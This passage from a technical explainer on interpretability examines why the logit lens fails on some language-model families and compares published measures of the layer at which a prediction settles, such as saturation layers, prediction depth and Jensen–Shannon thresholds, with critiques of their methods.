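| Oversized coordinate | (20, 2, 3): cat, 0.88 | (−20, 3, 1): sat, 0.55 | (−19, 3, 0) | (19, 3, 0) |

The final hidden states are (1, 5, 3) and (−1, 6, 1) in every version, so the model's output is always the same, but the lens readings go wrong in different ways. The rotation gives a different wrong token in each context, while the offset gives "cat" in both. With the oversized coordinate, the readout depends mainly on the sign of the first entry. In the second context, "sat" still leads, but "ran" is close behind at 0.38 because the normalisation shrinks the difference between the entries that separate them.

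The last layer cancels the offset by subtracting 6 in both contexts, so a lens could also cancel it by adding one constant vector. The other two changes need a correction that depends on the hidden state, such as the tuned lens's trained matrix.

### The families compared

The lens fails on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT even though they have shortcuts, so shortcuts alone can't make a model readable. It also fails on some models released after 2022. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni, OLA and Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni, the plain lens found a clear signal for the correct answer on standard questions. In Baichuan-Omni-1.5, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and OmniVinci, it found almost nothing at any layer, although trained linear classifiers could decode what the paper calls the misleading signal with 83–99% accuracy. The paper concludes that these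 models store the signal in directions that their unembedding matrices don't read.

The table below lists each older family's design alongside its symptoms. The dropout settings come from the public configuration files and code, which may not fully record how the developers trained each model.

| Family | Embeddings | Normalisation | Dropout | What the plain lens shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | tied | LayerNorm | 0.1 | readable guesses that improve with depth |
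| GPT-Neo | tied | LayerNorm | none | mostly unlikely tokens until late layers |
| BLOOM 560M | tied | LayerNorm, plus one directly after the embedding | none | often the input token, in more than half the layers |
| OPT 125M | tied | LayerNorm | 0.1 | often the input token, in more than half the layers |
| Pythia | untied | LayerNorm | none | usable readings, but worse than the tuned lens at every layer |
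| Llama 2 | untied | RMSNorm | none | on translation prompts, nearly uniform in the first half, then clear words |

Dropout, which Arora mentioned as a possible reason for GPT-Neo's oddity, sets randomly chosen entries to zero during training and could plausibly make middle layers more readable. In the offset version of the toy model, the last layer must subtract 6 from the first entry. If dropout deletes that part of the update, the final state in the first context is (7, 5, 3), and the model outputs "cat" instead of "sat". Training with dropout therefore penalises a model for leaving a large correction to a single layer.

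However, the table is evidence against dropout as the main explanation. Pythia and Llama 2 were trained without dropout and are still readable, so its absence doesn't make a model unreadable. OPT 125M was trained with it and still repeats its input. Dropout might matter in combination with some other feature of GPT-Neo, but testing that would require training the same model with and without dropout.

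BLOOM's extra normalisation could help the input token persist if it makes the first hidden state long. Gemma's scaling of its embeddings could have the same effect. In the toy model, the first layer changes the embedding of "cat" from (2, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 2), and the lens returns "ran". If the embedding were five times as long, the same update would give (9, 0, 2), and the lens would still return "cat", with a probability of 0.88. But the length of BLOOM's first hidden state also depends on the normalisation's learned scaling. The lens also repeats the input token in OPT 125M, which lacks the extra normalisation, so the normalisation at most makes the repetition worse. The BLOOM team's preliminary experiments with it were about stable training, not the lens.

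### Later updates with a non-zero average

Belrose and colleagues point out that if the later layers' updates are far from zero on average, a model may come to rely on that average as a constant term. The plain lens leaves this term out at every position, so it should favour the same tokens whatever the text, as it does with the toy model's offset. This fits the large bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B and the shared offset in the smallest GPT-Neo's embeddings, but not the repetition in BLOOM and OPT, where the favoured token changes with the position.

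One could test this without training anything. Averaging the layer equation over a corpus gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h_L]-\mathbb{E}[h_\ell]=\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\mathbb{E}[F_k(h_{k-1})] ,$$

so the average of all the missing updates is simply the difference between two average hidden states. Adding that difference to each state before decoding would show how much of GPT-Neo's failure the missing average explains.

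Belrose and colleagues do define a lens with only a learned constant,

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{debiased}}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell+b_\ell) ,$$

as a step towards the tuned lens. But their published comparisons set the plain lens against the full tuned lens, whose matrix can correct other faults as well. The closest result comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the constant vector supplied nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in the first third of the layers. That suggests the missing average can matter a great deal, but it doesn't explain why GPT-Neo is harder to read than GPT-2.

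*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tests a related idea on GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model from the 2020 post. Its method keeps the real feed-forward networks after the chosen layer but replaces each later attention output with a fitted constant, so the last position receives no further information from earlier ones. The method fits at most 76,800 numbers (48 × 1,600), compared with about 2.6 million in one tuned lens matrix. Yet its prediction loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35, a level the tuned lens didn't reach even at the last layer.

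By about layer 35, the last position holds nearly everything GPT-2 XL needs for its prediction, provided the later feed-forward networks can still process it. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using constants instead of zeros, because the method also keeps those networks, which the plain lens omits. It also comes from a model that is already readable with the plain lens.

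### Outlier dimensions

Outlier dimensions may explain some poor middle-layer readouts, but they don't always cause them. An outlier dimension should dominate the readout, as the oversized coordinate does in the toy model, and the final output can still be fine if the last layers reduce that dimension. In Pythia 12B, however, two outlier dimensions dominate the covariance from layer 4 onwards, and the lens still gives usable readings there.

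Macocco and colleagues set outliers to zero in the last layer, but they measured the effect on the model's own predictions, not on readouts from earlier layers. An equivalent test for the lens would replace the outlier entries of a middle layer with their average values in the last layer and check whether the readout improves.

Heimersheim's version of the smallest GPT-2 offers another possible test. He switched off its normalisation layers one at a time during fine-tuning. The resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a model he fine-tuned with normalisation. Without normalisation, an oversized entry can't shrink the others. Comparing lens readings from the two models could therefore show how much normalisation contributes. However, Heimersheim didn't make that comparison, and the lens doesn't fail on the GPT-2 family.

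More controlled work has examined where outliers come from. In theory, no single coordinate of the hidden state should be special, because a rotated model works just as well. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed the special coordinates seen in practice to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each dimension. According to Anthropic's abstract, they ruled out layer normalisation and rounding errors as the source. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced outliers in a model with 12 million parameters. Replacing Adam with SGD, a simpler algorithm that uses one step size for all dimensions, removed the special role of individual coordinates.

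This cause has been tested, but it explains why outliers lie along single coordinates, which can't by itself harm the lens. Rotating all the hidden states and weights together, as QuaRot does, spreads an outlier over many coordinates and leaves every lens readout unchanged. The lens is affected by how large a component of the hidden state is and whether later layers change it, not by whether it lies along a single coordinate. A model trained with SGD could still have one very large component in a direction not aligned with any single coordinate.

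### Drift and the last layer

Gradual drift should make readouts worse the further they are from the last layer, and a matrix fitted to each layer should improve them. Pythia matches both predictions. But Belrose and colleagues measured the drift in covariance only for Pythia 12B, and the lens works fairly well on the Pythia family. Because they don't compare this drift with the drift in GPT-Neo or BLOOM, drift can explain why a readout is imperfect, but not why the lens fails on one family and works on another.

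The tuned lens's success doesn't identify the fault either. Training the lens changes the readout but not the model, so its success shows only that a simple correction exists. In the toy model, one matrix could undo the rotation and another could undo the oversized coordinate, so a tuned lens could give a good readout in either case.

If the last layer alone changed the representation sharply, the middle layers could share coordinates with one another and still be unreadable, and keeping the last layer in the lens should repair nearly all of them. When researchers tried this on two of the failing families, it only partly repaired GPT-Neo's readouts, and BLOOM 560M's still needed the tuned lens's correction.

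This suggests that the last layer accounts for only part of the problem. But the test could underestimate the last layer's role, because that layer may translate only the kind of states it received in training. Pythia 12B's covariance also changes sharply at the last layer, so such a change doesn't necessarily make a model unreadable.

### Tied embeddings

All three families on which the lens fails have tied embeddings, while Pythia and Llama 2 have untied ones. But GPT-2 and Gemma 3 4B also have tied embeddings, and the lens works on GPT-2 and gave sensible readouts for Gemma 3 4B on the spider prompt. Tying therefore isn't enough to make the lens fail, but it could still contribute to one symptom, the repetition of the input.

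*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares each token's input and output vectors in models with untied embeddings. The average cosine similarity was 0.012 in a version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia 2.8B, so the two vectors are nearly at right angles. Decoding the first hidden state, the raw embedding, with the plain lens should therefore give the input token no particular advantage. With tied embeddings, the input token starts with a much higher score than other tokens, as in BLOOM.

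Among other recent models, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied and SmolLM2 as tied.

A tied matrix, which is shared between input and output, seems to be mostly an output matrix, so sharing probably doesn't make it decode badly. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a linear map between the vocabularies of a tied and an untied OLMo-1B and compared the vectors token by token. The tied matrix had an average similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.53 with its input matrix. During the first 1,000 training steps, about 70% of the gradient reaching the tied matrix came from the output side. Any harm from tying should therefore fall on the early layers, which have to work with embeddings better suited to output.

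Lopardo and colleagues looked for that cost with the tuned lens and measured the KL divergence that remained after training it. At the input, it was higher in the tied model of each pair:

- It was 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 for the untied version.
- It was about 17 bits for GPT-Neo-2.7B and 7 for Pythia 2.8B.
- It was about 25 bits for Qwen3-4B, which is tied, and 12 for the untied Qwen3-8B.

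In the second and third pairs, the curves began to converge around layer 10. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the first layers of tied models contribute less effectively but acknowledge that later layers may compensate.

The two largest values are suspicious, however. With GPT-Neo's vocabulary, which is the same as GPT-2's, a readout that gave every token equal probability would be at most 15.6 bits (10.8 nats) from the output, and both values are larger than that. The trained corrections for the early layers of the tied models therefore did worse than an uninformed guess, which suggests that their training had not finished.

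This could create a gap between tied and untied models even if their early layers held equally good predictions. A tuned lens normally starts out identical to the plain lens, so in a tied model it often begins by giving nearly all the probability to the input token. Training has to undo that before it can improve on a uniform guess. Lopardo and colleagues trained the corrections for the same number of steps in both kinds of model, so those for the tied models may simply have needed more training.

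The models in each pair also differ in ways other than tying. The two OLMo-1B models used different versions of their training dataset, the Qwen3 models differ in size, and Lopardo and colleagues mention the larger differences between GPT-Neo and Pythia. They had only one training run for each setting, so they couldn't measure how much two otherwise identical runs would vary.

### Training runs that change one thing

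Lopardo and colleagues also trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch twice, the second time multiplying the gradient from the input side by 5. After 10,000 steps, the shared matrix from the second run was more similar to an untied input matrix than the one from the first run (0.222 versus 0.216) and less similar to an untied output matrix (0.369 versus 0.384). Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, was slightly higher in the second run (36.6 versus 35.7).

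The balance of gradients therefore affects the shared matrix, although the effect was small. Lopardo and colleagues didn't check whether the change made the middle layers easier to read. A first test could apply the plain lens to the two existing OLMo-1B models, whose weights are public. A clean test would require training a new pair on identical data, with tying as the only difference.

He and colleagues instead varied the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. They trained three otherwise identical models with 31 million parameters, setting this rate to a quarter of its normal value, its normal value, or four times that. All three started from the same initial weights and saw the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. They then compared what a linear probe could find in the last hidden state with what the model's own unembedding matrix expressed.

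With a higher rate, the matrix developed earlier and the gap closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss. This shows that a training setting can change how readable a hidden state is at a given step, even with the same architecture and data. The result doesn't explain why GPT-Neo's middle layers are unreadable, because He and colleagues trained each model only once and studied the last layer.

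## Measuring the layer at which a prediction settles

The logit lens can be used to estimate how many layers a model needs for a particular prediction. Papers call this number the settling layer, saturation layer or prediction depth, and their definitions differ.

### One trajectory, three answers

Take an invented eight-layer model that reads "The cat sat on the". Its output is "floor", but the text continues with "mat". The lens gives these top-1 tokens:

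| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 token | same | floor | mat | mat | floor | bed | floor | floor |

There are at least three ways to date this prediction:

- The model's final token, "floor", first reaches the top at layer 2.
- "Floor" stays at the top from layer 7 onwards, so the prediction depth is 7.
- The true next token, "mat", first reaches the top at layer 3, and later layers replace it.

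Prediction depth is very sensitive to brief changes near the output. Without the single appearance of "bed" at layer 6, the prediction depth would be 5 instead of 7, while the other two numbers would stay the same. Kongmanee's question-answering experiment on GPT-2 used the gap between the layer where a token first reaches the top and the layer from which it stays there as a separate measurement. Finding the layer where the true next token reaches the top requires knowing how the text continues, and such a layer may not exist.

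Many papers plot something else again, the share of positions at each layer where the top-1 token matches the final output. A prediction that has settled by layer $\ell$ matches at $\ell$, and one that matches at $\ell$ has reached the top by then, so

$$\text{share settled by }\ell\;\le\;\text{share matching at }\ell\;\le\;\text{share that has matched at any layer up to }\ell .$$

A matching curve therefore overstates how many predictions have settled. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) used such a curve for a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and concluded that the bottom few layers determine roughly a third of its predictions.

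### Saturation events

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) counted settled predictions directly in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They define a saturation event as an update that moves the token the model finally predicts to the top rank, where it stays until the last layer. They recorded the layer of this event for 10,000 examples from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in the same 16-layer model (WikiLM) and in the 24-layer GPT-2. The table shows their figures added up by quarter of the network.

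| Where the prediction settles | WikiLM (16 layers) | GPT-2 (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 29% | 6% |
| Second quarter | 7% | 6% |
| Third quarter | 19% | 15% |
| Last quarter | 46% | 73% |
| Last layer alone | 15% | 34% |

For WikiLM, the 2020 estimate of a third was about right. GPT-2's predictions settle later, at layer 19.7 on average, or 82% of the way through the model, while WikiLM's settle at layer 9.9, or 62%. Geva and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 spreads its predictions over more layers. But depth alone may not explain the difference, because WikiLM's training text came from the same collection as the test text, and the models have different vocabularies. WikiLM's consists of 267,744 whole words, while GPT-2's includes word fragments.

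A program could save computation by stopping as soon as the prediction settles. But it can't confirm a saturation event as it happens, because the definition depends on layers that haven't run yet. Geva and colleagues therefore built a rule based on comparing the most active feed-forward weights with those in past saturation events. On WikiLM, stopping by this rule gave the model's final prediction 94.1% of the time and saved 3.2 layers on average. Based on the shares behind the table, a perfect rule would save about 6.1 layers.

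The published formula for these readouts leaves out the final normalisation. Dividing by σ can't change which token ranks first, but subtracting the mean and applying the learned scaling and shift can. Without these steps, the formula would not reproduce GPT-2's output even at the last layer. The paper reports that normalising makes little difference to the top 30 tokens for individual feed-forward weights, with an average overlap of 64.5%. Saturation depends only on the top token, so this comparison doesn't show how much the layer counts would change.

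Later work has found saturation in newer models too. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) shows it in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compares the two on a single prompt. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* covers six open models of 7 to 21 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B, and reports that tokens settle late in most of them.

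### What happens after the top token settles

After the top token stops changing, later layers can still change the tokens ranked below it. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) defines the *k*-th saturation layer as the one after which the *k*-th ranked token stops changing. In its illustration from the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, "toy" becomes fixed in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

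Across 60,000 tokens of news text, the average order was the same, with first place settling before second, second before third, and so on up to fifth. The analysis includes only positions where the top token settles within the first 85% of the layers, to leave enough layers to study. The "toy" example would not qualify. In the 24-layer GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues measured, only about 37% of predictions settle that early, so the result may describe a minority of positions.

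Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of separate tasks, deciding on one place in the ranking and then switching to the next. They see this as a challenge to the view that layers gradually refine a prediction. A simple classifier supports them by identifying from a hidden state, with 91.4% accuracy, which place the model is supposedly working on. (Guessing would give 20%.)

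However, the order also appeared in an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. It was weaker and held only up to fourth place, but the classifier still reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the architecture produces the order.

Simple statistics could explain much of this pattern. In a long list of random scores, the gaps tend to be widest at the top. The average gap between first and second place is roughly twice that between second and third, and three times that between third and fourth. Late-layer updates that are too small to change the top place can therefore still reorder the lower ones. On this explanation, the places settle in order without the model switching between tasks.

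To try to show that the switch is real, the researchers copied states between positions in the same text that had the same final prediction but different saturation layers. In one pair, the model predicts "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", but the prediction settles at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". When they copied the layer 25 state from "wanted" into the run at "the", as input to layer 26, the prediction there settled at layer 26. Across 200 such pairs, copying states from the saturation layer or later usually had this effect, and copying from earlier layers almost never did.

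One would expect this sharp change even without a switch. The copied state replaces everything at that position, and the same later layers process it in much the same context, so the trajectory should continue roughly as it did in the original run. "Artist" should stay at the top if it had already settled there, and otherwise settle only at some later layer. The experiment confirms that the hidden state contains what the later layers need to keep "artist" at the top, but not that it contains a signal to start determining the second-place token.

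One result suggests that the settling layer can help indicate whether a token is correct. Lioubashevski and colleagues checked how often the second-ranked token was right when the model's top prediction was wrong. It was right 32.0% of the time if it had settled in second place at least seven layers before the output, but only 17.1% of the time if it reached second place at the last layer. A program that chooses among several likely tokens could use this difference.

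### When GPT-2 first gets the next word right

*Darkness Visible* reports the accuracy of the plain and the tuned lens at each layer of the 12-layer GPT-2, over 204,800 tokens of WikiText-103. It also gives the share of tokens for which the tuned lens is right for the first time at each layer. The paper doesn't define "right", but it must mean matching the true next token, because both lenses score 39.0% at the last layer, where agreement with the model's own output would be 100%. In the table, layers run from 0 to 11, and the last column adds up the first-time shares.

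| Layer | Logit lens accuracy | Tuned lens accuracy | Tuned lens right at this layer or an earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 22.4% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 28.3% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 43.9% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 46.9% |

The paper calls the first-time share "first lock-in", but many of these tokens don't stay locked in. If they did, the last two columns would be equal. The tuned lens is right at some layer for about 47% of tokens, but the output is right for only 39%, so about 8% of all tokens are right at some layer and wrong at the output. These include at least 1.3% of all tokens that are still right at layer 10, because layer 11 gives a first correct reading for 3.0% of tokens but accuracy rises by only 1.7 points.

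Thirteen readouts give thirteen guesses, so a model whose top prediction switches between "a" and "the" will often be right at some layer by chance. The count therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 identified these words and then lost them. No single layer in the count is more accurate than the output, and getting the extra 8% would require knowing the answer in advance.

The layers at which most of the progress happens also depend on the lens. *Darkness Visible* describes a slow start, a "decision" phase at layers 7 to 9, and a final phase. With the tuned lens, accuracy rises by 5 to 6 points per layer in the decision phase, then by 2.4 and 1.7 points in the last two layers. With the plain lens, it still rises by 4.9 and 4.6 points in those layers, so the end of the decision phase is much clearer with the tuned lens.

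### Settling by the whole distribution

A top-1 token can be final while its probability is still far from final. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, therefore compare whole distributions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q) .$$

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and can't exceed 1 bit. The settling depth is the first layer whose divergence from the final output is 0.5 or less. This rule is lenient, although Chen and colleagues call it strict, because a layer counts even if the divergence rises above 0.5 again later. If the divergences at six layers are 0.8, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, the settling depth is 2, whereas a rule that required the divergence to stay below 0.5 would give 5.

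The threshold is also lenient. Suppose the final output gives "Rome" a probability of 1. A readout that gives "Rome" 30% and "Paris" 70% has a divergence of 0.49 bits, so it counts as settled even though its top-1 token is wrong. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. If the unit is nats, 13% for "Rome" would be enough.

Chen and colleagues used the measure to estimate how much effort a reasoning model puts into an answer. They calculated the share of generated tokens whose predictions settle in the last 15% of the layers, which for the 24-layer gpt-oss-20B means layer 21 or later. They tested eight variants of gpt-oss, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. For each combination of variant and question set, they sorted the answers into five groups by this share and correlated the groups' average share with their accuracy. The correlation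 was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations and averaged 0.69. Each correlation uses only five group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual answers, so the correlation across individual answers is probably much weaker.

*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar measure but sets a different threshold for each architecture. It finds that the measure alone marks so many tokens as deep that it can't identify the ones that matter for the answer. If the threshold must differ between architectures, the resulting depths can't show which of two models with different architectures settles earlier.

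### Prediction depth and the order of learning

To check whether a measured depth reflects anything about the model, researchers can compare it with a measure that doesn't involve layers. Belrose and colleagues did this with Pythia 12B, following work on image classifiers by Baldock and colleagues (2021). If some examples are harder than others, they should take longer to learn in training and need more layers in the finished model.

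One study used 143 training checkpoints to find, for each example in a set of multiple-choice tasks, the earliest step after which the model's answer no longer changed. It then measured each example's prediction depth in the finished model with each lens and calculated the rank correlation between step and depth. A correlation of 1 would mean that the later the model learned an example, the deeper the layer at which its prediction settles.

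| Task | What the model has to decide | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | which solution to an everyday physical problem works | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| QQP | whether two questions mean the same | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| ARC-Easy | school science questions | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science questions | 0.547 | 0.485 |
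| SciQ | science questions | 0.530 | 0.505 |
| WinoGrande | which of two nouns fits a gap | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| LogiQA | logic questions | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE | the same, with only two possible answers | 0.156 | 0.347 |

With the tuned lens, predictions for examples that Pythia learned later tend to settle in later layers on every task, though the correlation is mostly moderate. The logit lens gives a slightly stronger correlation on MNLI and WinoGrande and a clearly stronger one on RTE. On QNLI and QQP, its correlation is negative, so predictions for examples learned later appear to settle in earlier layers.

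Belrose and colleagues don't explain the negative values, but the readout's bias towards certain tokens could produce them. If the plain lens were biased towards "no" in the middle layers whatever the question, examples with the final answer "yes" would all have a high depth, and those with the answer "no" a low one. The correlation would then be negative if the model's "yes" answers became stable earlier in training, regardless of which examples were hard. If the "no" answers became stable earlier, the same bias would raise the correlation, so the logit lens's higher score on RTE doesn't necessarily mean that it measures difficulty better.

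Even the tuned lens's correlations don't prove that late examples need more computation. When two answers are nearly tied, another layer or another thousand training steps can reverse their order, so these examples would settle late on both measures. The model may also get a "learned" example wrong. Its final accuracy was 53.0% on QNLI, barely above guessing, and 21.4% on LogiQA, below guessing for questions with four options. For many of these examples, the training step is when a wrong answer became stable.

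### How much of the depth comes from the readout

A measured depth is the layer at which a particular readout becomes stable, so a better readout can change it by several layers. In the 12-layer GPT-2, the tuned lens is as accurate after layer 2 as the plain lens is after layer 6, but the difference shrinks to about one layer near the top. The plain lens therefore overestimates the depth at which the relevant information becomes available, especially for predictions that form early.

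A prediction's depth is meaningful only relative to a limit on how much computation the readout may do, so the tuned lens doesn't give the true depth either. In the largest GPT-2, a readout that keeps the later feed-forward networks can match the output more closely than the tuned lens does at any layer. A readout that reran all the remaining layers on the hidden states at every position would reproduce the output from any layer, so every prediction would have a depth of zero.

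The choice between the plain lens and the tuned lens depends on the question. Lioubashevski and colleagues argue against the tuned lens for their purpose because a readout trained to match the final output could hide changes among the lower-ranked tokens. The plain lens gives the depth needed for stopping the computation early and using the model's own output matrix, since it shows when that matrix gives the final answer. The tuned lens has worked better on Pythia for estimating how difficult an example is.

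Settling depths measured with the plain lens are least reliable for comparing model families. In the smallest GPT-Neo, nearly every prediction would appear to settle at the last layer because the earlier readouts are reportedly unusable. The same problem may explain some of the 34% of GPT-2's predictions that settle at the last layer. Comparing examples within one model is safer because they share the same readout, but results on QNLI and QQP show that even the order of the examples can depend on the lens. If the plain and tuned lenses rank the examples similarly, the difference in depth is more likely to come from the model.

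## Which predictions settle early and which settle late

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (October 2025, revised March 2026) compares kinds of predictions within the same model, where differences in depth are easier to trust than differences between models. It applies published tuned lenses to the 48-layer GPT2-XL and to three 32-layer models, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. Its account, called "Guess-then-Refine", resembles the three phases in the 2020 post, but its evidence consists of counts over many passages.

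### Common words first

The researchers cut Wikipedia passages at random points, recorded the top-1 token at every layer, and grouped these tokens by how often each occurs in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of the text, and those outside the 1,000 most frequent make up 35–40%.

In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent were the top prediction at about 10% of positions in the early layers and roughly 40% at the output. The other models showed similar trends.

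About 80% of Pythia's first-layer guesses from the top ten differed from the final prediction, and guesses from outside the top 1,000 almost always did. This "flip rate" compares one layer with the output, so a guess that disappears and later returns counts as unchanged.

The paper argues that the early layers have gathered little context, and that a frequent token is the best guess when nothing is known about the text. But about one in five of the early guesses survive, which is probably too many for guesses made without context. A readout that always returned "the" would match the output only where the final prediction is "the". That word makes up 4–5% of the text, and probably somewhat more of the final predictions, which favour common words. The first layer's state also reflects the current word, which helps a great deal because "the" is a good guess after "in" but a poor one after "very".

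### Whether the lens supplies the guesses

An obvious objection is that the tuned lens would favour frequent tokens in any layer that holds little information, because its training rewards it for matching the final output. Suppose that a layer's states contained nothing about the next token. The best readout would then give the same distribution $q$ at every position, and the $q$ with the lowest average divergence from the final outputs $p$ is simply their average:

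$$\arg\min_q\;\mathbb E\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\big]=\mathbb E[p] .$$

The top token of that average would be a very common one, such as "the", and the tuned lens would show it everywhere, even if nothing in the model's early layers favoured it. The plain lens, which is untrained, mostly shows rare tokens in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers came from the lens's constant vector, which is the same for every input.

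The researchers reply that the plain lens can't decode early layers, so its readouts don't show what those layers contain. They also note that every layer's correction is trained separately with the same loss. If the loss itself favoured frequent tokens, those tokens should dominate at every depth, but they dominate only in the early layers. This is a good answer to the claim that the loss always inflates common tokens, but not to the objection above, which predicts the effect only where states hold little information.

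In one control, they averaged each token's probability over many passages. In Pythia's early layers, the tuned lens's averages matched those of the final output, while the plain lens gave common tokens far too little probability. They conclude that the tuned lens doesn't inflate the probability of common tokens. However, a readout that returned the average distribution for every input would pass this test perfectly. If "the" had the highest average probability, at 5%, such a readout would rank it first at every position.

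In a second, more informative control, the researchers retrained Pythia's tuned lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, which gave it roughly the influence of a token ranked between 101 and 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top-1 token in the early layers, so its high rank doesn't depend on frequent training on that token. But the experiment reduced the weight of only one token, and the lens corrects the hidden state as a whole. A correction that raises "a" and "of" could easily raise "the" too, since Macocco and colleagues found dimensions in the last layer that favour common words as a group.

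The counts are sound, but it is unclear how much they reflect Pythia rather than the lens. One test would be to give the tuned lens each layer's average hidden state, which contains nothing about a particular passage. If the same few tokens ranked highest, the lens could be producing most of the early guesses by itself.

### Function words, content words and facts

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also compares how deep in the model different kinds of words first become the top prediction. For each word class, the researchers gave each model 100,000 passages and classified the word it predicted. For facts, they used MQuAKE, a dataset of factual questions, and kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly. The table gives approximate average layers, out of 32.

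| Predicted token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 20 |
| Answer of a single token | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer answer | 25 | 25 |

Prepositions and punctuation also became the top prediction at much earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives. In three-token answers, Pythia's first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at about 20 and the third at about 12. For example, "The Statue of Liberty is located in" should be followed by "New York City", and "City" is much easier to predict once "New York" is in the text.

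These are the layers where a token first reaches the top, which may be well before it settles there. The order was similar when measured by the layer where each token last reached the top. At layer 10, the lens's top token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction for function words and punctuation as for content words.

The objection about frequent tokens is especially serious for function words. If the lens returns "the" whenever a state contains little information, every final prediction of "the" will seem to form early. The plain lens avoids this problem. In Kongmanee's example sentence, it showed "in" and "of" early in GPT-2, but those are only two words. A fairer test would compare function words with equally frequent content words, though few content words are that common.

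This problem affects the results for facts less, because names are seldom among the ten most common tokens. But tokenisers tend to give common names a single token and split rare ones, so longer answers may take more layers because they are rarer. The researchers suggest instead that the model has to predict the rest of a long name before producing its first token. They also looked at wrong answers, using Google's Gemini 2.5 to identify where each one ended. The difference between short and long answers disappeared, but later tokens still generally settled at earlier layers than the first one.

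The comparison between positions also covers different sets of questions. For three-token answers, Pythia's results include 409 prompts for the first token and 924 for the third, presumably because a model can often finish a name it couldn't have started. Some of the difference between 27 and 12 may therefore come from the different questions.

### Gathering the options, then choosing

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* describes two steps in how models answer multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained four solved examples followed by a new question. The permitted answers usually rose to the top of the tuned lens's ranking within the first half of the layers, and later layers mostly reordered them.

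The type of answer becomes clear much earlier than the answer itself. For MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D, Pythia-6.9B's top-ranked letter kept changing between layers, with some preference for A in the middle layers. For film reviews from SST, "positive" ranked higher on average than "negative" until the last layer.

To check the two steps without a lens, the researchers used activation patching. They took the hidden state at the answer position while a model processed a film review, and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed an exam question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a layer after a transition around the middle of the network.

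They also estimated the transition from the tuned lens, as the first layer at which the permitted answers fill all the top places. The estimate agreed well with the patching results for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. For Llama3-8B it gave too late a layer, because "neutral" ranked among the top answers to film reviews although it wasn't an option, and one of the exam letters sometimes appeared in lower case. Since the test requires exactly the right tokens in every top place, the lens can fail it even when the model has already identified the task.

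The patching result is good evidence that the position has settled on a type of answer by the transition. It is weaker evidence about when the model chooses between "positive" and "negative", because the researchers counted the two answers together. They could have found the layer at which that choice became fixed by checking whether the inserted state produced the correct verdict on the original review.

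### When middle layers are more accurate

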